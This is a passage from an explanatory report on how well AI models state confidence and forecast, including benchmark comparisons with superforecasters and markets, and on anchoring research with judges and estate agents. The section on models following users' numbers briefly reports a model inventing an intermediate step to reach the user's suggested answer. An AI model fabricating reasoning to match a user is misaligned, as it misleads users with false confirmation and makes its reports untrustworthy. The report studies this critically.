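If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.70 and its wrong ones 0.20. The average target is still 0.40, the success rate, but right answers have higher targets than wrong ones.

The model solves many questions every time or never, so 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1. Training on them unchanged would create a new kind of clustering. The researchers therefore picked the same number of examples for each of 100 target values, 34,900 in all. They fine-tuned the model to reproduce the target scores for both right and wrong answers, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer was right, so that it would not learn to copy its own mistakes.

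The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B as percentages. "Separation" is the chance that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one.

| Training | Calibration error, maths | Separation, maths | Calibration error, general | Separation, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 71.9 | 46.9 | 65.7 |
| CalibSFT only | 14.2 | 79.9 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| RLCR only | 14.5 | 82.4 | 31.2 | 69.4 |
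| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6 | 86.3 | 18.2 | 71.3 |

The combination did best on every measure and was slightly more accurate than RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved the averages for four other reinforcement learning methods. The general questions are a harder test because all the training used maths, and even the best version was off by 18 points on average on them. A nurse or an accountant using such a model would ask questions even further from its training.

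CalibSFT can also make a model too cautious. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-8B got about 94% right before and after CalibSFT, but its calibration error rose from 3 to 31 points, presumably because the balanced examples had taught it to use low scores as often as high ones. Reinforcement learning brought the error back down to 3. The researchers confirmed the benefit on a small Google model but didn't test any model close in size to the leading commercial systems.

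### GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on business documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six commercial models on a task closer to office work. Each model searched a folder of invented finance and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, such as whether a fund's rules allowed it to hold convertible bonds on a given date. The model had to give each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. Sánchez ran every question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder (the "clean" condition) and three times with many others added (the "buried" condition).

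With clean documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 of its answers in the top band. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the scale.

| Stated confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: right | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 0 | – | 1 | 100% |
| 60–79 | 0 | – | 5 | 80% |
| 80–89 | 0 | – | 20 | 65% |
| 90–100 | 123 | 82.9% | 97 | 94.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98.5, nearly 16 points above its accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a similar gap. All its clean answers were also in the top band, with an average confidence of 99.9 and an accuracy of 85%. In Fable 5's top band, average confidence and accuracy were almost equal.

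Sánchez doesn't calculate Brier scores, but a rough one for GPT-5.6 Sol is easy to work out by treating its confidence as a constant 0.985:

0.829 × (1 − 0.985)² + 0.171 × 0.985² ≈ 0.166

If GPT-5.6 Sol had instead stated its average accuracy, 0.829, as its confidence after every answer, its score would have been 0.829 × 0.171² + 0.171 × 0.829², or about 0.142, which is better than its actual score.

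The same calculation makes Fable 5 look less impressive than the table suggests. Its Brier score, calculated from the average confidence in each band, is about 0.093, only slightly better than the 0.095 it would get by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy of 89.4%. Its lower scores did flag some doubtful answers, as only 65% of those in the 80–89 band were right, but its average confidence in that band was much higher, at 86.

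In the buried condition, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave 118 of 123 answers a confidence score of 90 or more, and 81% of those answers were right. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in that condition had a score of at least 80. No model declined to answer, but declining earned no credit on the test.

These results come from only 41 questions. Sánchez puts the margin of error on each accuracy figure at 7 to 8 points, and the true margin is probably wider because the three runs of a question aren't independent. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong because they used a different format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 answers from wrong to right across the six models and two conditions. Two questions were defective, and a third had an answer key that required something the question didn't ask for. Under a provisional regrading,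 the share of wrong answers with a score of 80 or more fell from 72% to about 50%, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be somewhat less overconfident than the published figures suggest. Sánchez doesn't rank the models on these results, and argues that users need a link from each claim to its evidence more than they need a confidence score.

### How the wording of a question changes the number

People also ask models how likely something is in a described situation, rather than how sure they are of an answer. These probabilities change with details of the request. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), models read a short description of a scene and gave the probability that a statement about it was true. In separate conversations, they did this again with an extra piece of information that made the statement more or less likely. For example, it has probably rained if the ground is wet and people are carrying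 umbrellas, but rain is less likely if there is a water-splashing festival nearby.

The new information began with "Here is something else you learned" half of the time and "Someone said that" the other half. In 13 of the 15 model set-ups, the second wording moved the probability 2 to 9 points less in the expected direction. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its probability by an average of 24.7 points for unfavourable information presented as fact, but by 16.5 points for the same information presented as hearsay.

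Giving less weight to hearsay is reasonable, but moving an estimate in the wrong direction is harder to justify, and that also became more common. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of such cases rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. The scenes are labeled only for whether the new information should raise or lower the estimate. Without correct probabilities, the experiment can't show whether the models moved too much or too little, and these judgments are harder to score than forecasts, which can eventually be checked against an outcome.

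### Asking for several estimates

Models often give extreme probabilities when asked for a single number. Jhang instead asked for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and took their weighted average. The table shows how often the result was extreme (5% or less, or 95% or more) and how far the probability moved in the expected direction when the new information was presented as fact.

| Model | Extreme answers: one estimate | Extreme answers: five | Movement: one estimate | Movement: five |
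|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

The five-estimate answers look more cautious, but for the two small models, much of that caution came from responding less to the evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol's response to the evidence weakened only a little, and it still gave fewer extreme answers.

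A follow-up in November, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), gives an example of the procedure. GPT-6.1 Sol was given a description of Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird species he sees, and estimated the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one number, it wrote 2%. Asked for five, it wrote 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted average is 1.925%. The extra decimals come from the averaging and don't make the estimate better supported than 2%.

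When the model produces the third estimate, it has already written "0.5%" and "1%". Unlike a regeneration test, a range of 0.5% to 5% therefore doesn't show how much separate answers would vary.

Asking a model for several weighted estimates instead of one can increase or reduce its error, depending on the model and the task. In one test, Jhang told models how a situation had turned out and then asked for the probability of that outcome, which should be close to 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates increased the error of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by more than 10 points but reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 4.

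Asking for weights can itself make estimates less accurate. In another experiment, Jhang compared five estimates with weights to five without, on problems whose correct probability could be calculated. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.8 points on problems about updating a probability given evidence. On problems that described the same groups by either their success rates or their failure rates, it raised the error by 2.1 points and widened the gap between answers to the two versions by 3.9 points. When Jhang ignored the weights in replies that already contained them, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points, which shows that the request had changed the estimates themselves and that the averaging did not cause the added error.

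### What models mean by "unlikely"

When a model writes "unlikely" instead of giving a number, the reader still has to decide roughly how likely that is. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people.

On average, the models put the words in the same order as people and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost the same values, but they rated the other words higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People disagree about that word, with some taking it to mean a chance near zero and others near 50%.

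The models' values for "likely" and "unlikely" were also closer to exact opposites, which would add up to 100. The total was about 96 for the models and 85 for people, partly because the models gave "unlikely" a higher value. Someone who reads that side effects are unlikely may therefore picture a smaller risk than the model would assign to that word. The researchers didn't test how readers react to the models' own sentences.

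Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more consistent across attempts but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a 90% chance after reversing the scale in its explanation. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a value of 1 because it had estimated how often the prompt's unusual quotation marks would appear in ordinary text.

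To check whether each model used the words consistently, Petridis and colleagues gave it a number, asked for a matching expression, and then asked in a new conversation what number that expression meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average difference of about 25 points. Four small models did worse than that, including Llama 3 8B at 27.7, and Mistral 7B's final numbers had no detectable relation to the original ones.

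Newer and larger models can translate between words and numbers fairly reliably when that is the whole task. But in an ordinary answer, nobody has given the model a number to translate. It may write "unlikely" because the word suits the sentence, and if a user then asks for a percentage, it will produce one that fits the word.

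## When an unsourced forecast is still informative

A 35% chance that a bridge will open before June can't have a source the way a census figure does. A forecaster can cite evidence, such as delays on similar bridges, but getting from the evidence to 35% takes judgment. The number may still be worth using if the same forecaster has given many such probabilities and they have scored well. A third party can check that record, so it provides some of the assurance that a source provides for a statistic. But the record applies to a whole procedure, which includes the particular model, its instructions and tools, and the kind of question it was answering.

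A low Brier score alone does not show that a model's forecasts are informative. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a constant forecast can score well when most events turn out the same way. If 10% of the events in a test happen, answering 10% every time scores 0.09 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. Researchers therefore compare models with simple rules, people or prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36%.

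A forecast can be less accurate than another and still add information to it. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than market prices, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone, so the forecasts must have contained information that the traders had missed.

Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, ran a similar test on company earnings, comparing forecasts from a startup called Samaya with analysts' estimates. Samaya won 40 times out of 50. That is a good result, but counting wins ignores the size of the errors. Companies also tend to beat analysts' estimates, so raising every estimate a little would probably win more often than not.

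### Keeping the answers out of the test

A model asked to forecast the 2022 World Cup may be repeating the result from its training data. Testers can choose events from after its training, but a model with web search might still find the result. The safest method is to ask before anyone knows the outcome, though researchers then have to wait for the results. ForecastBench, one of the main tests, works this way, and the research group Epoch AI notes that this rules out contamination from training data. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from data such as share prices and economic statistics.

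In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding and Guo, 2026), four leading models searched the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The four models favoured the same result in 92% of matches, so a user would seldom have got a different opinion by consulting more than one.

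Asking a model for a forecast before the outcome is known keeps it from knowing the answer, but it can still draw on other people's forecasts. One of the four models cited the betting market in every forecast, and another cited it in only 12%.

### Models and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench first compared them with models in 2024, on 200 questions. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public and 0.136 for the best model without access to crowd forecasts. The best model with access to them scored 0.122.

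AI models had probably closed the gap with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute runs ForecastBench and lets entrants use search and other tools. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). These p-values mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it.

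The superforecasters had also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with forecasts people made two years earlier. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

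ForecastBench showed the superforecasters the market price on market questions, and it normally shows models the price too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much this matters from results up to 11 August. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so higher is better. The scores below are adjusted for question difficulty.

| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
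|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, no price shown | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, price shown | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

When ForecastBench's own models weren't shown the market price, they did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. They did much better when they were shown it, but would have done better still by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have beaten it significantly if tested alone. On the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had resolved, the superforecasters' unadjusted Brier score was 0.083, better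 than the market's 0.100.

On the forecasting platform Metaculus, bots that compete with professional forecasters can search the news but can't see the professionals' predictions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of the same ones. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another, and gave the bots a head-to-head score in which zero means equal accuracy. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), they scored −0.26, which is far too close to zero to show that either team was better (p = 0.935).

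The best forecasting systems are therefore about as accurate as very good human forecasters on the questions in these tests. This isn't true of AI forecasts in general. When Metaculus combined the forecasts of all 274 of the summer's bots instead of the top ten, the score fell to −12.08.

### Hourly estimates of the US economy

Official economic statistics are a useful test because the government publishes the answer on a fixed date. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, from August 2026, four AI agents with web search estimated each of 16 US indicators every hour until its official release. The agents used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models, and the study covered releases from December 2025 to early May 2026. The prompt required a number for every indicator, even if the agent was uncertain.

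The researchers compared the agents with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate from a survey of professional economists. The agents were instructed to look for expert consensus, but Bloomberg sells its survey by subscription, and the researchers found no sign that the agents were copying it. The researchers weighted each of the 16 indicators by how strongly surprises in it usually move share prices, then combined them into a score where zero means as good as the consensus. GPT-5 scored +0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three agents scored below zero.

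Accuracy varied a lot between indicators. The table covers the releases for February and March 2026.

| Indicator | Agents compared with economists, close to release |
|---|---|
| GDP, durable goods orders | No agent clearly better |
| Consumer prices (two measures), consumer spending, retail sales | No agent better; economists' errors close to zero |
| Industrial production, manufacturing survey | Claude and Qwen narrowly level or better |
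| Producer prices, services survey | All agents better |
| Monthly change in jobs | All agents better |
| Unemployment rate | Only GPT-5 and Claude better |
| Four housing indicators | Agents usually better |

The agents did well on producer prices and jobs, where the economists made large errors, and added nothing on consumer prices, where the economists were almost exactly right. The comparison covers only two months of releases, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

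Before the March unemployment rate was published on 3 April, GPT-5 estimated it at between 4.40% and 4.45%. The official rate was 4.30%, and within a day GPT-5's estimates had moved to that figure and stayed there. Its estimates of economic growth followed the same pattern. GPT-5 gave its forecasts in the same format as the published numbers it later copied.

The earlier estimates were also so consistent that a regeneration test would have found almost the same answer hour after hour, yet the official rate was outside their entire range. The second decimal in 4.45% was false precision too, since the government publishes the rate to only one decimal place. The error was larger for consumer price inflation. The official March figure was 3.3%, while the paper reports GPT-5's estimates before the release as about 2.6% in one place and around 3% for the final two days in another.

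The paper argues that GPT-5's earlier errors probably came from poor forecasting rather than poor searching, because the model found the official figures so quickly. That is plausible, but a headline statistic is much easier to find than the scattered clues that might have predicted it.

They also collected 7,078 short explanations that GPT-5 gave for its estimates in later months. Nearly all named sources, and when the researchers recomputed 652 calculations, 93% were right. But where an explanation contained both a checked calculation and a final forecast, the two differed in 69.5% of cases, often because the model had adjusted the result. In one example, GPT-5 started from $24,066 billion for the first quarter, added 1.3% growth to get $24,379 billion, and then lowered that ("shave modestly") to $24,050 billion. A reader who checked the sources and the multiplication would have found nothing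 wrong, but 1.3% was an annual rate, so growth over one quarter should have been only about a quarter of that. The final figure is also lower than the first quarter's, so the "modest" adjustment turned growth into a slight decline.

### From a good average to a single forecast

A system can have a good average score and still have a very uneven record. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were close because the bots often won by more when they won. Scores also depend on the mix of questions. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome almost certain. A good score on such questions is weak evidence of how well a system will forecast a close election.

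Forecasts can also contradict each other. Suppose a system gives each of two candidates a 60% chance in a race that only one can win. A trader could sell the system a contract on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. At 60 cents per contract, the trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Researchers look for such contradictions before the outcome is known by asking a model about related events and checking whether its answers are consistent with the rules of probability. They have found that more coherent forecasts tend to have better Brier scores later. But coherence is only a minimum requirement, since changing both forecasts to 50% would remove the contradiction without showing who is ahead.

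Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as how a new policy would affect crime. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. If a bad economy helps the opposition win an election, a forecast of a weak economy after an opposition win could be right even though the opposition did nothing to weaken it.

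Long-range forecasts have hardly any track record yet. ForecastBench asks about events between a week and ten years away, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that most questions resolved so far are short-range. A system that gives a probability for an event in 2036 may have an excellent record over two months, but nobody can check whether that accuracy lasts for ten years.

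One-off events are also hard to score, because even well-calibrated forecasters will see some events happen that they gave a 5% chance. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI did solve one, which gives the forecast a terrible Brier score of 0.90, but a single miss doesn't show that the forecasters were poorly calibrated. Better evidence against them is that, by Alexander's account, they have underestimated AI progress every year.

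An ordinary chat answer also doesn't come from the procedure that earned the score. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Even Metaculus's own simpler bots get a news summary and a prompt to consider how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed. In spring 2026, none of them reached the top ten. After surveying 39 developers about an earlier tournament, Metaculus concluded that when everyone uses a leading model, the procedure built around it makes a much larger difference.

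Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems and will match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. The economic study suggests how much a model's accuracy can also depend on the procedure. In July and August 2026, the researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 both as a single agent with the usual prompt and as a team, with one agent coordinating, one researching and one checking. The single agent scored −0.080 and correctly predicted whether a figure would be above or below the economists' consensus 38% of the time. The team scored +0.020 and got the direction right 54% of the time.

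## Anchoring: how a number pulls later estimates

Someone who reads that a project has a 35% chance of finishing on time may dismiss the figure and still give a lower estimate than they would have given without it. This is anchoring, the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate. It makes fabricated numbers harder to counteract, because they can influence even people who don't believe them. Most of the research is older than chatbots and uses numbers that experimenters chose or generated at random.

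### The wheel of fortune

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment. Participants estimated percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries. An experimenter first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their estimate. The median estimate of the African share was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

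The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995, compares the gap between the estimates with the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. Unlike the weight of advice, the index doesn't require anyone to make an estimate before seeing the number. But it can't show which anchor had the larger effect. To find out whether the 20-point gap came mostly from the 65 or mostly from the 10, researchers would need a third group that saw no number.

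People can also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 for the first group and 512 for the second. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, and those who began with 8 × 7 had a higher starting point. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

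Probabilities can also act as anchors. In another experiment, most people preferred betting that they would draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting it back each time, to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red. The first bet had a 48% chance of winning (0.9⁷), and the second had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this preference to people starting from the 90% and not lowering it enough. A plan with seven steps, each 90% likely to succeed, would look safer than it is for the same reason.

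### Fifty years of experiments

Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, covers 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884).

Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages, divided by how much individual answers typically vary within the groups:

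g = (average after high anchor − average after low anchor) / pooled standard deviation × c

The factor c corrects for a slight exaggeration of the effect size in small samples. With 40 participants it is about 0.98, so the correction is usually small. If estimates follow a bell curve, a g of 0.825 means that the average person who saw the high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80% of those who saw the low one.

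The anchoring index and Hedges' g can give quite different impressions of the same experiment, because only g depends on how much individual estimates vary. Suppose the average estimates after anchors of 10 and 65 are 25 and 45. The index is then 0.36. Hedges' g is about 0.83 if individual estimates have a standard deviation of 24 points, but 2 if the standard deviation is 10.

Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, which inflates averages like this one. Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it. The abstract of an earlier version of their paper, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the resulting reduction in the effect as small.

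Results varied widely around the average. About 94% of this variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Effects were weaker or absent when people saw the number only incidentally, when it measured a different kind of quantity from the one they were estimating, and when it was random. They were also weaker in experiments that paid people for accuracy or tried to reduce the bias.

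Incidental numbers are numbers that people see without having to compare them with anything, such as the number on a football player's shirt. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, argues that the evidence for their effect on estimates is untrustworthy because of publication bias. One study it discusses used sales data for 1,477 cars and found an effect of only about 0.2, even though the number was in plain view and related to the bids. A chatbot's made-up failure rate for restaurants is different because the reader is paying attention to it and it concerns what they want to know.

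Comparing old experiments can mislead, because those that paid participants may also have differed in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* describes an experiment with 1,968 people that avoided this problem by varying the conditions directly. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that its hypotheses and methods were recorded before data collection started. Paying participants for accuracy made little or no difference, as in the wheel experiment. Anchors had less effect when they were less informative about the answer, when participants felt they knew the subject, and when the researchers used a debiasing technique. They had more effect when they were more extreme and when participants had an additional mental task.

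### Four explanations

Tversky and Kahneman thought people start from the anchor and adjust, but stop too soon. In a later version of this idea, people move away from the anchor in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who considers anything from 25% to 45% plausible would stop near 25% when starting from 10, and near 45% when starting from 65.

One weakness is that plausible anchors also influence people, as Englich (2006) points out in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of anchoring in courts. Someone who starts at 35% in the example has no reason to adjust. Another weakness is that time pressure doesn't seem to strengthen anchoring. If people adjust in steps, hurrying them should leave their estimates closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 898 people.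 In the largest, 368 people estimated quantities such as the top speed of a house cat. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average, and the others took 9.9. The anchors had a large effect, but it wasn't significantly larger for the people in a hurry. Across all four experiments, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Two of these experiments were weak tests. Participants marked a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number, and the anchoring effect mostly disappeared, which left little for time pressure to increase. In a third, on the lengths of rivers, the time limit halved the time people took, but they didn't report feeling more hurried. Röseler and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step version of adjustment is wrong, but they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising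 explanation, perhaps one in which people move back and forth. The results of the experiment with 1,968 people fit adjustment fairly well, but they also fit theories in which anchors matter more when people's own estimates are noisier.

A second explanation is selective recall, which psychologists call selective accessibility. People briefly consider whether the anchor might be the right answer, and this brings to mind facts that support it. A judge considering a nine-month sentence would think of what makes the offence serious and still have those facts in mind when deciding. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that incriminating arguments came to mind more readily for participants who had seen a high sentencing demand. However, Röseler and colleagues cite failed attempts to replicate key results behind the theory and consider it falsified.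 The results of the experiment with 1,968 people also fit adjustment better than selective recall.

A third view is that the anchor changes how people use the scale without changing their beliefs. After hearing a demand for 34 months, a judge may think an offence is as serious as before, but 20 months now seems light, so the judge chooses a higher number. Supporters of this view have run experiments in which anchors shifted people's numbers without any apparent change in what they believed. If so, anchors should matter less on scales with fixed limits. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in a meta-analysis, *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, and got contradictory results. The effect was larger on scales with fixed limits in studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, but smaller in studies that compared high and low anchors.

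The simplest explanation for anchoring is that people take the number as a hint. A shopkeeper who asks whether a lamp costs more or less than $80 seems to imply that it costs about $80. Hints can't fully explain the effect, because people's estimates also move toward numbers from a wheel they have watched somebody spin. But they probably contribute, since random and uninformative anchors have weaker effects. In the legal studies, however, relevant numbers had only slightly larger effects than irrelevant ones when compared with no anchor (0.59 against 0.52), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

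These explanations aren't mutually exclusive, and none accounts for all the results. They have different implications for someone who reads a fabricated risk figure. If the number only distorts the scale, the reader's view of the danger may be unchanged even though the figure they enter on a form is wrong. Selective recall would be worse, because it would also leave the reader with a one-sided set of reasons. A reader who takes the figure as a hint is reasoning sensibly from bad information, which is partly why researchers disagree about whether following AI advice is anchoring.

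### Judges and estate agents

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 29 studies of legal decisions such as damages and prison terms. The participants were 6,372 laypeople and 2,177 legal professionals, including 244 law students. The effects in the table are in Cohen's d, which is Hedges' g without the correction for small samples.

| Comparison | All participants | Corrected for publication bias | Professionals | Laypeople |
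|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| High against low anchor | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Professionals were slightly less affected than laypeople in both kinds of study, but neither difference was statistically significant. The correction for publication bias, which estimates how many results went unpublished and adds them, cut the effects by about a third. Such corrections are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

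Anchors can affect judges' sentences even when the judges have good reason to ignore them. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe a study in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months for the same crime. The anchoring index is about 8/22, or 0.36, similar to that for the wheel.

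Englich, Mussweiler and Strack went further and told participants that the prosecutor's demand was a random number. Practising judges and prosecutors, averaging 13 years of experience, read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. The prosecutor demanded either three or nine months on probation, and those who saw nine months gave higher sentences. In a follow-up, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Afterwards 79% said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it still affected their sentences. Englich reports that in related experiments, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their decisions.

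These famous studies were small, with 39 people in the random-number experiment and 52 in the dice experiment. The effects were 0.71 and 0.80, respectively. Larger studies broadly support these findings, but their results vary more. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found that misleading reference numbers influenced damages and sentences in experiments with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Bystranowski and colleagues calculated effects ranging from 0.14 to 0.95 from that research.

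Even a number meant to restrain a decision can act as an anchor. Englich cites experiments in which a legal limit on damages led to higher awards, presumably because people who would have awarded much less were drawn towards the limit.

In a classic 1987 experiment, Northcraft and Neale found that anchors also biased estate agents' estimates of house prices. Englich lists it among the studies in which professional experience gave no protection. A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports an anchoring index of 67% for professional agents, meaning that anchors $30,000 apart would produce estimates about $20,000 apart. A real asking price contains some information about a house's value, so some influence is reasonable, but an index of that size leaves fairly little room for the agents' own assessment.

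### Warnings and "consider the opposite"

Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to reduce it much. Englich cites experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1996) in which warning people beforehand didn't reduce the effect. Some later research suggested that warnings might work when people had come up with the anchor themselves, as with the multiplication problem, but a replication attempt cited by Röseler and colleagues found no benefit. One likely reason is that people who are warned still don't know how far the number has moved them, or what they would have thought without it. The dice rolls influenced the lawyers even though most of them knew the result was irrelevant.

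"Consider the opposite" gives people a more specific task, which is to think of reasons the anchor might be wrong before they make their estimate. Someone who has read that 60% of restaurants close within a year might recall several that have been open for decades, or consider that closures get more attention than survivals. In a 2000 study by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, car experts who had to argue against an anchor were less influenced by it when they valued a used car. The technique came from the theory of selective recall, and it should work by bringing to mind the facts that the anchor led people to overlook. If that theory is wrong, the technique might still work by making people adjust further from the anchor.

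Both the meta-analysis of fifty years of research and the experiment with 1,968 people found weaker anchoring with debiasing techniques. Some anchoring remained, however, and people may not use these techniques on a busy working day, when no experimenter is insisting on them.

A competing number may also protect against anchoring, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the legal studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the effect was 0.40 when another party had offered a different figure and 0.63 when nobody had. In studies that compared high and low anchors, the effect was larger with a competing figure (1.18 against 0.84), though that difference could be due to chance. A competing number is itself an anchor, so it helps only if it is closer to the truth or errs in the other direction.

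### Models follow their users' numbers

A number in the prompt can also anchor a language model, shifting the number in its answer. Suppose a user asks, "What share of small bakeries close within three years? I'd guess about 40%." The guess may make figures near 40 more probable. If the model answers "around 38%", the user may think a second source has confirmed the guess, although the guess may have largely determined the answer. In the cosine example described earlier, Claude even invented an intermediate step that led to the user's answer.

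A regeneration test can make this worse if the user pastes in the same question each time. The answers may agree closely because the same guess of 40% influenced all of them. Changing the guess to 15%, or leaving it out, would better show how much the estimate depends on it.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, adapted the wheel experiment for models. They asked, for example, whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then how many there are. Each model usually answered each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed by a statistically significant amount and the anchoring index was above 0.4. In a separate test, they put an irrelevant sentence, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114",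 before the question and counted the questions for which the answers changed substantially.

| Model | Average anchoring index | Questions anchored by a comparison | Questions affected by an irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|---|
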